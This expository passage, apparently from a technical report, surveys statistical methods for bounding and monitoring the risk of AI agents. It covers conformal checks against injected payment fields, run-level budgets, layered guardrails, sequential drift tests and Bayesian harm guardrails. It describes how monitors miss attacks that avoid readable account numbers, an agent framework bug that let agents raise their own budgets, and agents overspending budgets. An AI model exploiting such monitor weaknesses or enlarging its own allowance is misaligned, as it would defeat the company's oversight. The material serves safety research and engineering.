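If the next field comes from the same distribution, the probability that it contains a violation and still passes is at most α, averaged over possible calibration sets. This method is called *conformal risk control* and is related to the conformal calibration that set the purchasing network's credit line. When a field fails the check, the program restores a trusted value if it has one. Otherwise, it blocks the call or asks a person.

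Even if no violation passes, the left-hand side is 1/(n + 1), so a 1% limit requires at least 99 past fields. The runs contained enough target fields but at most 22 credentials per calibration set, so Rahman and colleagues grouped credentials with targets and commands. The 1% limit applies to the group as a whole and doesn't guarantee 1% for credentials alone, just as the overall limit didn't protect targets.

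Such a limit applies to each field separately, so an agent that makes 20 payments could meet a 1% limit and still send at least one payment to the wrong account in up to 20% of runs. The violation rate also includes fields that nobody attacked. In the benchmark, 85% to 94% of target fields were attacked, but if attackers target only one in a thousand of the company's payments, a monitor that lets every attack through has a violation rate of 0.1% and meets the 1% limit. Rahman and colleagues offer a version that calibrates only on attacked fields, which a company with few attacks should prefer.

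Without a defence, agents completed 35.1% of their tasks. With separate limits, they completed only 9.9% when the program blocked suspicious calls and 25.2% when it restored trusted values. The program also interfered with 30.6% of harmless fields. These figures were calculated from recorded runs, so the agents had no chance to try another way after a block.

The guarantee holds even with a poor detector, but the worse the detector, the more harmless fields the method interferes with. When attackers avoided leaving the account number in readable text, the score was worse than chance at recognising violations. After recalibration, the method still kept violations to 0.04%, but only by interfering with 84% of harmless fields. Without recalibration, a fixed threshold that ignored roles let through 60% of violations in the worst case.

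### Shares too small to measure

The limits above apply to one step or one field. *CENTRY* (Banerjee and Raju, 2026) is meant to limit risk over a whole run. It infers from an agent's behaviour how much risk comes from the agent's training data, hardware and model. Each of these components has a risk budget. At every step, CENTRY predicts the probability that each component will exceed its budget at each of the next T steps, and it restricts the agent if any of these probabilities is too high.

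Banerjee and Raju write δ for the permitted probability that any component exceeds its budget at any of the T steps, so their δ is a violation level and not a confidence failure. They use Boole's inequality to divide it equally among 3T events. Each prediction must then satisfy

predicted probability ≤ δ/(3T) − calibration error,

where the calibration error is the most by which a prediction can fall short of the true probability. The proof is sound, but the shares become tiny. The last column of the table shows how many independent observations without a single violation it takes to establish that an event is rarer than its share, by the zero-failure rule at β = 1%.

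| Steps T | Share of each event at δ = 5% | Clean observations needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.17% | 2,760 |
| 100 | 0.017% | 27,600 |
| 1,000 | 0.0017% | 276,000 |

At T = 1,000, each share is one in 60,000. Even with 276,000 clean observations, the calibration error would take up the whole share and leave no room for predicted risk. If the company reduced the calibration error to 0.1%, which would already be excellent, the inequality could hold for at most 16 steps.

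The calibration error must cover every situation the agent can get into, not just the average one, so the company would need observations of each kind of situation. It would also have trouble counting violations. In CENTRY, a component's risk is the *expected* harm it causes, and a violation occurs when this expectation exceeds a budget. Nobody can observe an expectation in a single step the way they can observe an overdraft. Defining risk this way also means that the guarantee permits actual harm as long as the expected harm stays within budget.

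CENTRY acts on ratings that stand in for the true risks. Banerjee and Raju prove that the probability of a true risk exceeding its budget is at most the probability that the rating exceeds its threshold plus the probability that the rating stays within it while the true risk is too high. The second probability, that the monitor misses an excessive risk, must also fit into a share of one in 60,000. Banerjee and Raju say that the calibration must be shown empirically for each system, and their illustrative example doesn't supply that evidence.

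Testing a finished agent on whole runs avoids these small shares, but it can't identify which step to block, which is what CENTRY needs its predictions for.

### Three layers of checks

*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) divides the risk among kinds of checks instead of among steps. In its example, a robot visits residents in a care home. The first layer checks the plan against the caregiver's instructions and the rules, before the robot observes the building. The second checks whether the robot may act in the present situation, and blocks the visit to a room where a medical procedure is under way. The third monitors the robot's movement and limits the force of its arm. Each layer's guarantee holds provided that the previous layer's guarantee has been met, an arrangement engineers call an *assume–guarantee*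 contract.

They argue that no single layer could run all three checks, because the information for each becomes available at a different time. One program could run each check at the right time, but they argue that it would contain the three layers inside it. The claim is therefore true but modest, since it concerns when checks have to happen and leaves open how many components a designer should build.

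Suppose each of three layers meets its guarantee in 99% of runs. By Boole's inequality, at least one layer fails in at most 3% of runs, so the system is safe in at least 97%. This bound holds however the failures are related. If the failures are independent, the system is safe in 0.99³, or about 97.03%, of runs. If no two layers ever fail in the same run, the true figure is exactly 97%, slightly below the independent estimate. If all three layers use the same language model and fail in the same runs, the true figure is 99%, higher than both the bound and the independent estimate.

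Assuming independence is far more dangerous when the layers are backups for one another. If all three look for the same fraudulent invoices and each misses 1% of them, one in a million gets past all three when the misses are independent, but as many as one in a hundred can when the layers share a blind spot.

Boole's inequality holds even when the layers' failures overlap, but the resulting bound can be wrong if the figure for any single layer is wrong. Suppose the company uses the same language model to judge the tests, and this model misses a kind of violation that occurs in 5% of runs. All three layers may score 99% in the tests, which by Boole's inequality would make the system safe in at least 97% of runs, but it is actually safe in at most 95%.

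Bensalem and colleagues prefer a formula that is exact without independence:

P(safe) = P(layer 1 holds) × P(layer 2 holds, given layer 1) × P(layer 3 holds, given layers 1 and 2).

To use it, the company measures the second layer only on runs where the first held, and the third only on runs where both earlier layers held. Bensalem and colleagues doubt that standard statistics can supply these numbers. Their stronger reason is that successive steps within a run depend on one another, so the company can't count them as separate tests. Their other reason, that a language model may give different plans for the same instruction, is weak, because random output is no obstacle if the company tests a frozen agent on independently drawn tasks and counts each run once.

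The zero-failure rule requires 459 clean runs to certify 99% for one layer at β = 1%. If all three layers hold in the same 459 runs, those runs certify 99% for the whole system, which is better than the 97% the company gets by combining three certificates. The separate figures are still useful for finding which layer fails, and they are all the company has if it tested the layers separately.

### Whether agents can ration a budget themselves

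A company could skip the monitor, give the agent its risk budget, and tell it to use the budget wisely. *ALLOCBENCH* (Wang and Xu, 2026) tests whether language models can do something similar. Its budget is for building tools rather than taking risks, but the agent must still choose between using it now and saving it for later.

The agent sees 60 problems of eight types, one at a time. Three common types make up about 85% of the problems on average, and the other five are rare. The agent doesn't know in advance which types are common, and it may build at most three tools, each of which handles one type from then on. Waiting until a type comes up a second time loses one point, while building a tool for a rare type uses up a slot that could have earned about 17 points. A good agent therefore almost never builds a tool the first time it sees a type. Wang and Xu made sure that at least one of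 the first three problems was of a rare type, so that an agent that built tools immediately would waste part of its budget.

They presented the same sequences in four ways. In the first, the problems were coloured balls that the model could keep or pass. The second used real mathematical problems, but the model only had to say "keep" or "pass". In the third, the model had to write code to keep a problem, but nobody checked whether the code worked. In the fourth, it had to write a working script and run it. The table shows how often the models spent part of their budget on a type they were seeing for the first time.

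| Model | Coloured balls | Problems, no code | Code, unchecked | Working scripts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28% | 33% | 99% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4% | 0% | 92% | 99% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 15% | 29% | 85% | 88% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24% | 0% | 39% | 100% |

All four models could ration a budget in the abstract game, but none did when they had to build real tools. They still waited when they only had to say "keep" or "pass", so the mathematics wasn't the cause. Their reasoning changed too. Opus wrote that it was too early to commit when the game used coloured balls, but when it had to write scripts, it started one for the first problem and mentioned the budget only when almost none of it was left.

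Training on the abstract game didn't fix this. Wang and Xu used reinforcement learning to teach a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model to wait, which cut its rate of first-sight spending on coloured balls from 74% to 6%. The model also waited when the balls became coins in a treasure chest or arrows in a quiver, but it didn't get better at rationing scripts.

The experiment has only 24 sequences, all with the same budget and the same mix of common and rare types, and developers have released stronger models since. Models might also treat a risk budget more carefully than a limit on scripts. But a good answer to a question about risk budgets is poor evidence that an agent will keep to one while it works. The company can have a program outside the model track the budget, deduct the estimated risk of each call, and refuse any call that exceeds what remains. An agent that uses up its budget too quickly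 then leaves some purchases unmade, but it can't exceed the budget unless the risk estimates are too low.

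## What human overseers can ask for and act on

Suppose a vendor offers the company a purchasing agent and calls it "99% safe". The manager who has to approve it can't check this claim, because the vendor hasn't said what counts as unsafe or what the 99% is a share of. If 99% of purchases cause no overdraft and failures are independent, nearly 10% of ten-purchase runs still contain one. If 99% of runs contain no overdraft, a company with one run on each of 250 working days has a 92% chance of at least one overdraft a year. The figure might also be the vendor's confidence in a test rather than a failure rate.

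### A claim that someone can check

A checkable claim has eight parts:

| Part | The vendor's claim, rewritten |
|---|---|
| Event | The balance falls below zero after any purchase |
| Population of tasks | Shopping lists drawn at random from last quarter's orders |
| Horizon | One run of ten purchases |
| Violation level ε | 1% |
| Confidence failure β | 1% |
| Version tested | The model, instructions and tools as frozen on 1 December |
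| Assumptions | Test runs and later runs are i.i.d., the bank reports every overdraft, and the agent behaves the same in tests |
| If an assumption fails | A person approves every purchase until the vendor has repeated the test |

Under the zero-failure rule, 459 runs without a failure support this claim. The manager can now ask, for example, how many of those runs involved a foreign-currency supplier. The claim includes the model version because a new model needs new test runs, as Bensalem and colleagues point out.

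*DEPLOY-RL* (Jang, Baek and colleagues, 2026) proposes a *deployment contract* for factory controllers trained by reinforcement learning. The contract specifies a distribution of operating conditions, a maximum failure probability ε of 5%, an error level α of 10% and a fallback controller. A neural network estimates a new policy's failure probability from stress tests, and conformal calibration on 500 other policies provides a margin q to allow for underestimates. If the estimate plus q is at most 5%, the operator deploys the policy. If the estimate alone is above 5%, the operator rejects it. Otherwise, the method abstains and the fallback controller runs the plant.

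The guarantee is that a policy from the same source as the calibration policies has at most a 10% chance of being both unsafe and deployed. The share of deployed policies that are unsafe can be much higher than 10%. If the operator considers 1,000 policies and deploys 200, half of those 200 could be unsafe. If fewer than 10% of all the policies are unsafe, deploying all of them would meet the guarantee.

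The simulations are more encouraging. On a paper machine and a standard chemical-plant benchmark, 4.4% of the deployed policies were unsafe, compared with 8.6% for the best alternative, and 88.6% of policies received a definite decision. But when actual conditions differed from the contract by 30%, the unsafe share rose to 19.4%, or to 9.2% with regular recalibration. An operator who relies on such a contract therefore needs someone to check that the plant's conditions still match those in the contract.

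### Budgets that decide what needs approval

A risk limit can also determine which actions need a person's approval. Low-risk actions go ahead, actions with serious or uncertain consequences wait for approval, and the run stops or switches to a fallback when its budget runs out. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), on agents that operate computer networks, gives each run budgets for tool calls, tokens, time and the risk of a harmful change. The system can tell the person who takes over why it stopped. If it lacked evidence, that person needs to get more information, and if it used up its risk budget, they need to decide whether to accept more risk.

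The agent must not be able to approve its own requests or enlarge its own budget. In *Concordat* (2026), a framework for building agents, the model can request approval, but a separate function supplied by the application grants or refuses it. An agent that hands work to another also transfers part of its own budget, so the two can't both spend the same allowance. An early version accepted negative transfers, which let an agent increase its own allowance. It also failed to account for an exhausted dollar budget. These faults, since fixed, show that a budget protects the company only if someone has tested the code that enforces it.

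Overseers also have limited reviewer time to allocate. Suppose the agent proposes 1,000 purchases a week, the company tolerates an average of 0.5 wrong payments a week, and a reviewer catches 90% of the wrong payments among the purchases they check.

| Purchase | Number per week | Risk of each | Expected wrong payments | Review time | Prevented per reviewer hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular supplier | 900 | 0.01% | 0.09 | 2 minutes | 0.0027 |
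| New supplier | 80 | 0.5% | 0.40 | 10 minutes | 0.027 |
| Changed bank details | 20 | 5% | 1.00 | 30 minutes | 0.09 |

Without review, the company expects 1.49 wrong payments a week. Ten hours of review cover all the purchases with changed bank details and reduce this to 0.59. Checking 20 of the new suppliers as well takes another 3.3 hours and reduces it to the limit of 0.5. If the reviewer has only ten hours, the agent can instead meet the limit by delaying 18 purchases from new suppliers. If the reviewer spent the ten hours on purchases in the order they arrived, the company would expect 1.24 wrong payments a week, more than twice as many as when the reviewer checks the purchases with changed bank details.

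These figures depend on the 90% catch rate, which the company can measure by adding known bad invoices to the queue. If reviewers rush and catch only 60%, ten hours of review leave 0.89 wrong payments a week.

Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026), in *The CASE Framework*, add that reviewers must be able to handle the busiest period, not just the average one. If all 20 changes of bank details arrive on Monday and the reviewer has two hours a day, the last one waits until Friday. A system that approves requests automatically after a day would let most of them through unchecked.

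Another proposal is to adjust an agent's freedom to its record. An agent with a target of 99.95% correct decisions is allowed two errors in 4,000 decisions. It gets more freedom while much of this error budget remains, and its work returns to human review as the budget runs out. This works best when errors are common and do little harm. In the purchasing example, an agent exactly on target makes at least two errors, enough to use up the budget, in 59% of four-week periods, so it would often lose its freedom through bad luck. An agent with twice the permitted error rate would still have budget left in 9% of periods. The budget also shrinks only after something has gone wrong, unlike one that deducts risk in advance.

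### Noticing that the violation rate has doubled

A manager who checks the record every week needs a test that allows for repeated checks. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) explains that ordinary confidence intervals are valid only at a sample size chosen in advance. Applying a test with a 5% chance of a false alarm at ten evenly spaced times as the data accumulate raises that chance to about 19%, and with enough checks a false alarm becomes almost certain. *Who Drifted* (2026) applied a standard test of this kind to streams of language-model evaluations, and it raised false alarms on 75% of the unchanged streams in one dataset and 67% in the other.

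An *anytime-valid* test avoids this. Suppose the company wants to know whether the overdraft rate has risen from the permitted 5% to 10%. It starts with a score of 1. After each run with an overdraft, it multiplies the score by 0.10/0.05 = 2, and after each clean run by 0.90/0.95 ≈ 0.947. These factors are the ratios of how likely each outcome is at the two rates. If the true rate is 5%, the average factor is

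0.05 × 2 + 0.95 × 0.947 = 1,

so the score behaves like the money of a gambler in a fair game. A gambler who starts with 1 and stops on reaching 100 can succeed at most 1% of the time, because otherwise the average winnings would be positive. This is *Ville's inequality*. If the company raises the alarm when the score reaches 100, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1%, however often anyone looks. The runs don't even have to be independent, provided the chance of an overdraft in the next run is at most 5% whatever has happened before.

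The speed of detection depends on how rare violations are. The table assumes that the rate has already doubled when the test starts.

| Permitted rate | Doubled rate | Average number of runs before the alarm | At ten runs a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | about 235 | 3 to 4 weeks |
| 1% | 2% | about 1,240 | 4 months |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | about 12,500 | more than 3 years |

Counting violations is therefore too slow on its own for rare harms, so the company also needs to watch for near misses and changes in the tasks.

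A long record of good performance also delays the alarm. After 1,000 runs at a rate of exactly 5%, the score has typically fallen to less than a millionth. If the rate then doubles, the alarm takes about 1,040 runs instead of 235. To shorten this delay, the company can start a new test every month and keep the older ones running. It raises each test's threshold from 100 to 1,200 to keep the chance of any false alarm from a year's 12 tests at 1%. A new test then needs about 355 runs to detect a doubled rate. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) describes the general problem as a choice between fewer false alarms and faster detection.

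A monitor can use the same kind of ratio to decide when to interrupt a single run. *E-valuator* (2025) scores an agent's progress after each step and compares how likely the scores so far would be in failed and in successful runs. If it interrupts once the scores are at least 20 times as likely in failed runs, it interrupts at most 5% of successful runs, provided that both distributions are known. This guarantee doesn't limit how many failing runs it misses.

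All these tests count only detected violations. A fraudulent supplier, for example, may go unnoticed for months. If a language model judges the runs, a change in the judge can look like a change in the agent, so *Who Drifted* checks the judge separately.

### Testing to find failures and testing to bound their rate

The company tests the agent before release to find serious faults so that it can fix them, and to estimate how often the finished agent fails. The tests that are best at finding serious faults give a misleading estimate of the failure rate.

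Maji and Ghose Chowdhury (2026), in *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation*, studied how to find the most serious failures with few trials. They recorded 824 trials of a GPT-4o agent on 70 airline-booking tasks and compared methods by replaying these recordings. Each task had a fixed impact score, from 1 for looking up information to 5 for an irreversible action. Their method, a form of *Thompson sampling*, works as follows:

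1. Keep a probability distribution for each task's failure rate, based on its results so far and on results from similar tasks.
2. Draw one possible failure rate from each distribution.
3. Multiply it by the task's impact score and run the task with the highest product.
4. Update the distributions and repeat.

Thompson sampling keeps exploring uncertain tasks because they sometimes get high draws, and it soon abandons tasks that never fail. With 50 trials, it found 86.1% of the impact-weighted failures that an oracle knowing every result in advance could have found, compared with 24.9% for testing all tasks equally. A simpler rule, which usually picked the task with the highest impact times observed failure rate, reached 82.1%, so most of the gain doesn't require Thompson sampling. The advantage over equal testing shrinks with more trials, and at 700 trials equal testing reached 81.2%.

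Judging by the paper's cost figures, the agent failed in about 87% of the 50 trials chosen by Thompson sampling but in about 43% of those spread equally. Someone who took 87% as the agent's failure rate would overestimate it by a factor of about two. An unrepresentative selection can also hide failures. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury warn that a task with few trials is unexamined rather than verified safe.

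The reweighting used for a changed policy also works here, if the tester knows the chance of choosing each task. Suppose foreign-currency suppliers appear in 1% of real runs but in 50 of 100 tests. The agent fails 25 of those 50 tests and one of the other 50. The raw failure rate is 26%, but the weighted rate is 0.01 × 50% + 0.99 × 2%, or about 2.5%. With adaptive testing, the selection chances and the weights change after every result. It is simpler to search for failures first, fix them, freeze the agent, and then run new tests drawn at random. Jang and colleagues likewise use separate conditions for failure search and calibration.

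### Blocking actions that a plausible theory calls harmful

Random tests give an average over many situations, but an overseer often has to decide about one action in a situation that may never have occurred before. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a guardrail for such decisions. The guardrail assigns a probability to each of many theories of how the world works and updates these probabilities as observations arrive. It blocks a proposed action if the probability of harm is above a threshold under any theory that remains plausible.

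Suppose a supplier has sent new bank details, and the guardrail blocks payments with more than a 5% risk of harm.

| Theory | Probability given the evidence | Predicted chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier has changed banks | 90% | 1% |
| A clerk may have mistyped the details | 9% | 20% |
| The email is fraudulent | 1% | 90% |

The weighted average is 3.6%, so a guardrail that used the average would allow the payment. Bengio and colleagues instead rank the theories by probability and keep each one whose probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and the theories ranked above it. With α = 5%, the first two theories remain, and the guardrail blocks the payment because the second predicts a 20% risk. With α = 0.5%, the fraud theory also remains, which raises the bound to 90%.

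The proof uses the same argument as the monitoring test. If one of the theories is true, the inverse of its probability given the evidence doesn't rise on average. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the true theory's probability ever falls below β times its starting value is therefore at most β. If α is smaller than β times that starting value, then with probability at least 1 − β the true theory always stays on the list, and the highest prediction on the list is never below the true risk. The observations need not be i.i.d. If they are, the paper shows that after enough data the guardrail needs to check only the theory with the highest product of probability and predicted harm, but the theorem doesn't give the number of observations required.

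This caution can rule out harmless actions. If the true theory starts with a probability of 10% and β is 5%, α must be below 0.5%. If it starts at one in a million, α must be below one in 20 million, and almost any harmless action will look dangerous under some theory on the list.

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail in a small simulated game with ten actions, where too high a reward caused an explosion. With a low α, the guardrail blocked nearly everything, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α close to 1, explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it did about as well as averaging the theories. The threshold applies to each action separately, and the paper notes that if 25 actions each carry a 10% risk, the chance of at least one explosion is 93%.

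The guarantee requires the true theory to be among the candidates from the start, a definition of harm, and probabilities that are extremely hard to compute for realistic theories. It also requires accurate records. The theories "harm has occurred" and "someone has recorded harm" make the same predictions until the recording fails, after which the data support the second theory, which is wrong. Bengio and colleagues suggest treating tampering with the records as a harm in itself, so that the guardrail tries to prevent the first instance.

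*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a critical note on the paper, accepts the proofs but questions whether anyone could enforce their conditions without assuming the safety the proofs are meant to establish. This is a serious objection to using the bound as a certificate. In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio argues that more computing power makes the estimated probabilities more accurate, so safety could improve as AI becomes more powerful. This would help with the computation but would not add a missing theory to the list.

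LawZero, where Bengio is scientific director, is continuing this work by developing a "Scientist AI" that only estimates probabilities and has no goals of its own. A follow-up paper, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), argues that such a predictor would be accurate and safe, and derives a safety bound for its use as a guardrail. This addresses a danger that the 2024 paper left open, that errors in the estimator could themselves cause harm. The new paper also discusses what a concrete design would require, so the proposal is still some way from a product that a company could test.

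### Who sets the limit

None of these methods determines how much risk is acceptable. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* calls ε a deployment parameter, not a constant that the language model can supply. The vendor shouldn't choose it alone either, because the company and its suppliers bear most of the harm.

For the most powerful AI systems, developers rarely state such a number. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, describe the thresholds in companies' safety frameworks as "largely qualitative and/or capability-based". A typical phrase is "meaningful uplift" in someone's ability to make a biological weapon. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a framework whose thresholds depend on how far a model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario. Neither phrase gives a probability. California's SB 53 concerns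 risks of more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, but these numbers define the event and do not set ε.

There are good reasons to hesitate before setting numerical limits on the risk of harm from AI. Engineers can list most of the ways a reactor might fail, but Jackson and colleagues point out that general-purpose AI can fail in ways nobody has listed. Data on catastrophes are scarce, so a figure such as 0.01% may be an expert's guess that looks like a measurement. A limit on named harms can also distract from unnamed ones, and a developer may treat the limit as an allowance to use up.

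However, a company that doesn't state a limit on the failure rate still accepts one. If it releases an agent after 300 clean tests and asks for no other evidence, it has accepted that the failure rate may be as high as 1.5% (at β = 1%). Stating that limit would have let others object to it. Jackson and colleagues argue that regulators could also use numbers to compare risks and judge whether a safeguard is worth its cost. For harms without a usable failure record, it is more honest to give a range, with its sources and assumptions, than a single figure.

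For ordinary overdrafts, the company can set ε from the number it would tolerate. At ten runs a day, one overdraft a year means an ε of about 0.027% per run. The zero-failure rule then requires about 16,800 clean runs at β = 1%, or more than four and a half years of normal operation. If the company can't wait that long, it can accept more overdrafts, limit the agent to cheaper purchases, or have suppliers quote binding prices so that a simple program can enforce the limit exactly.
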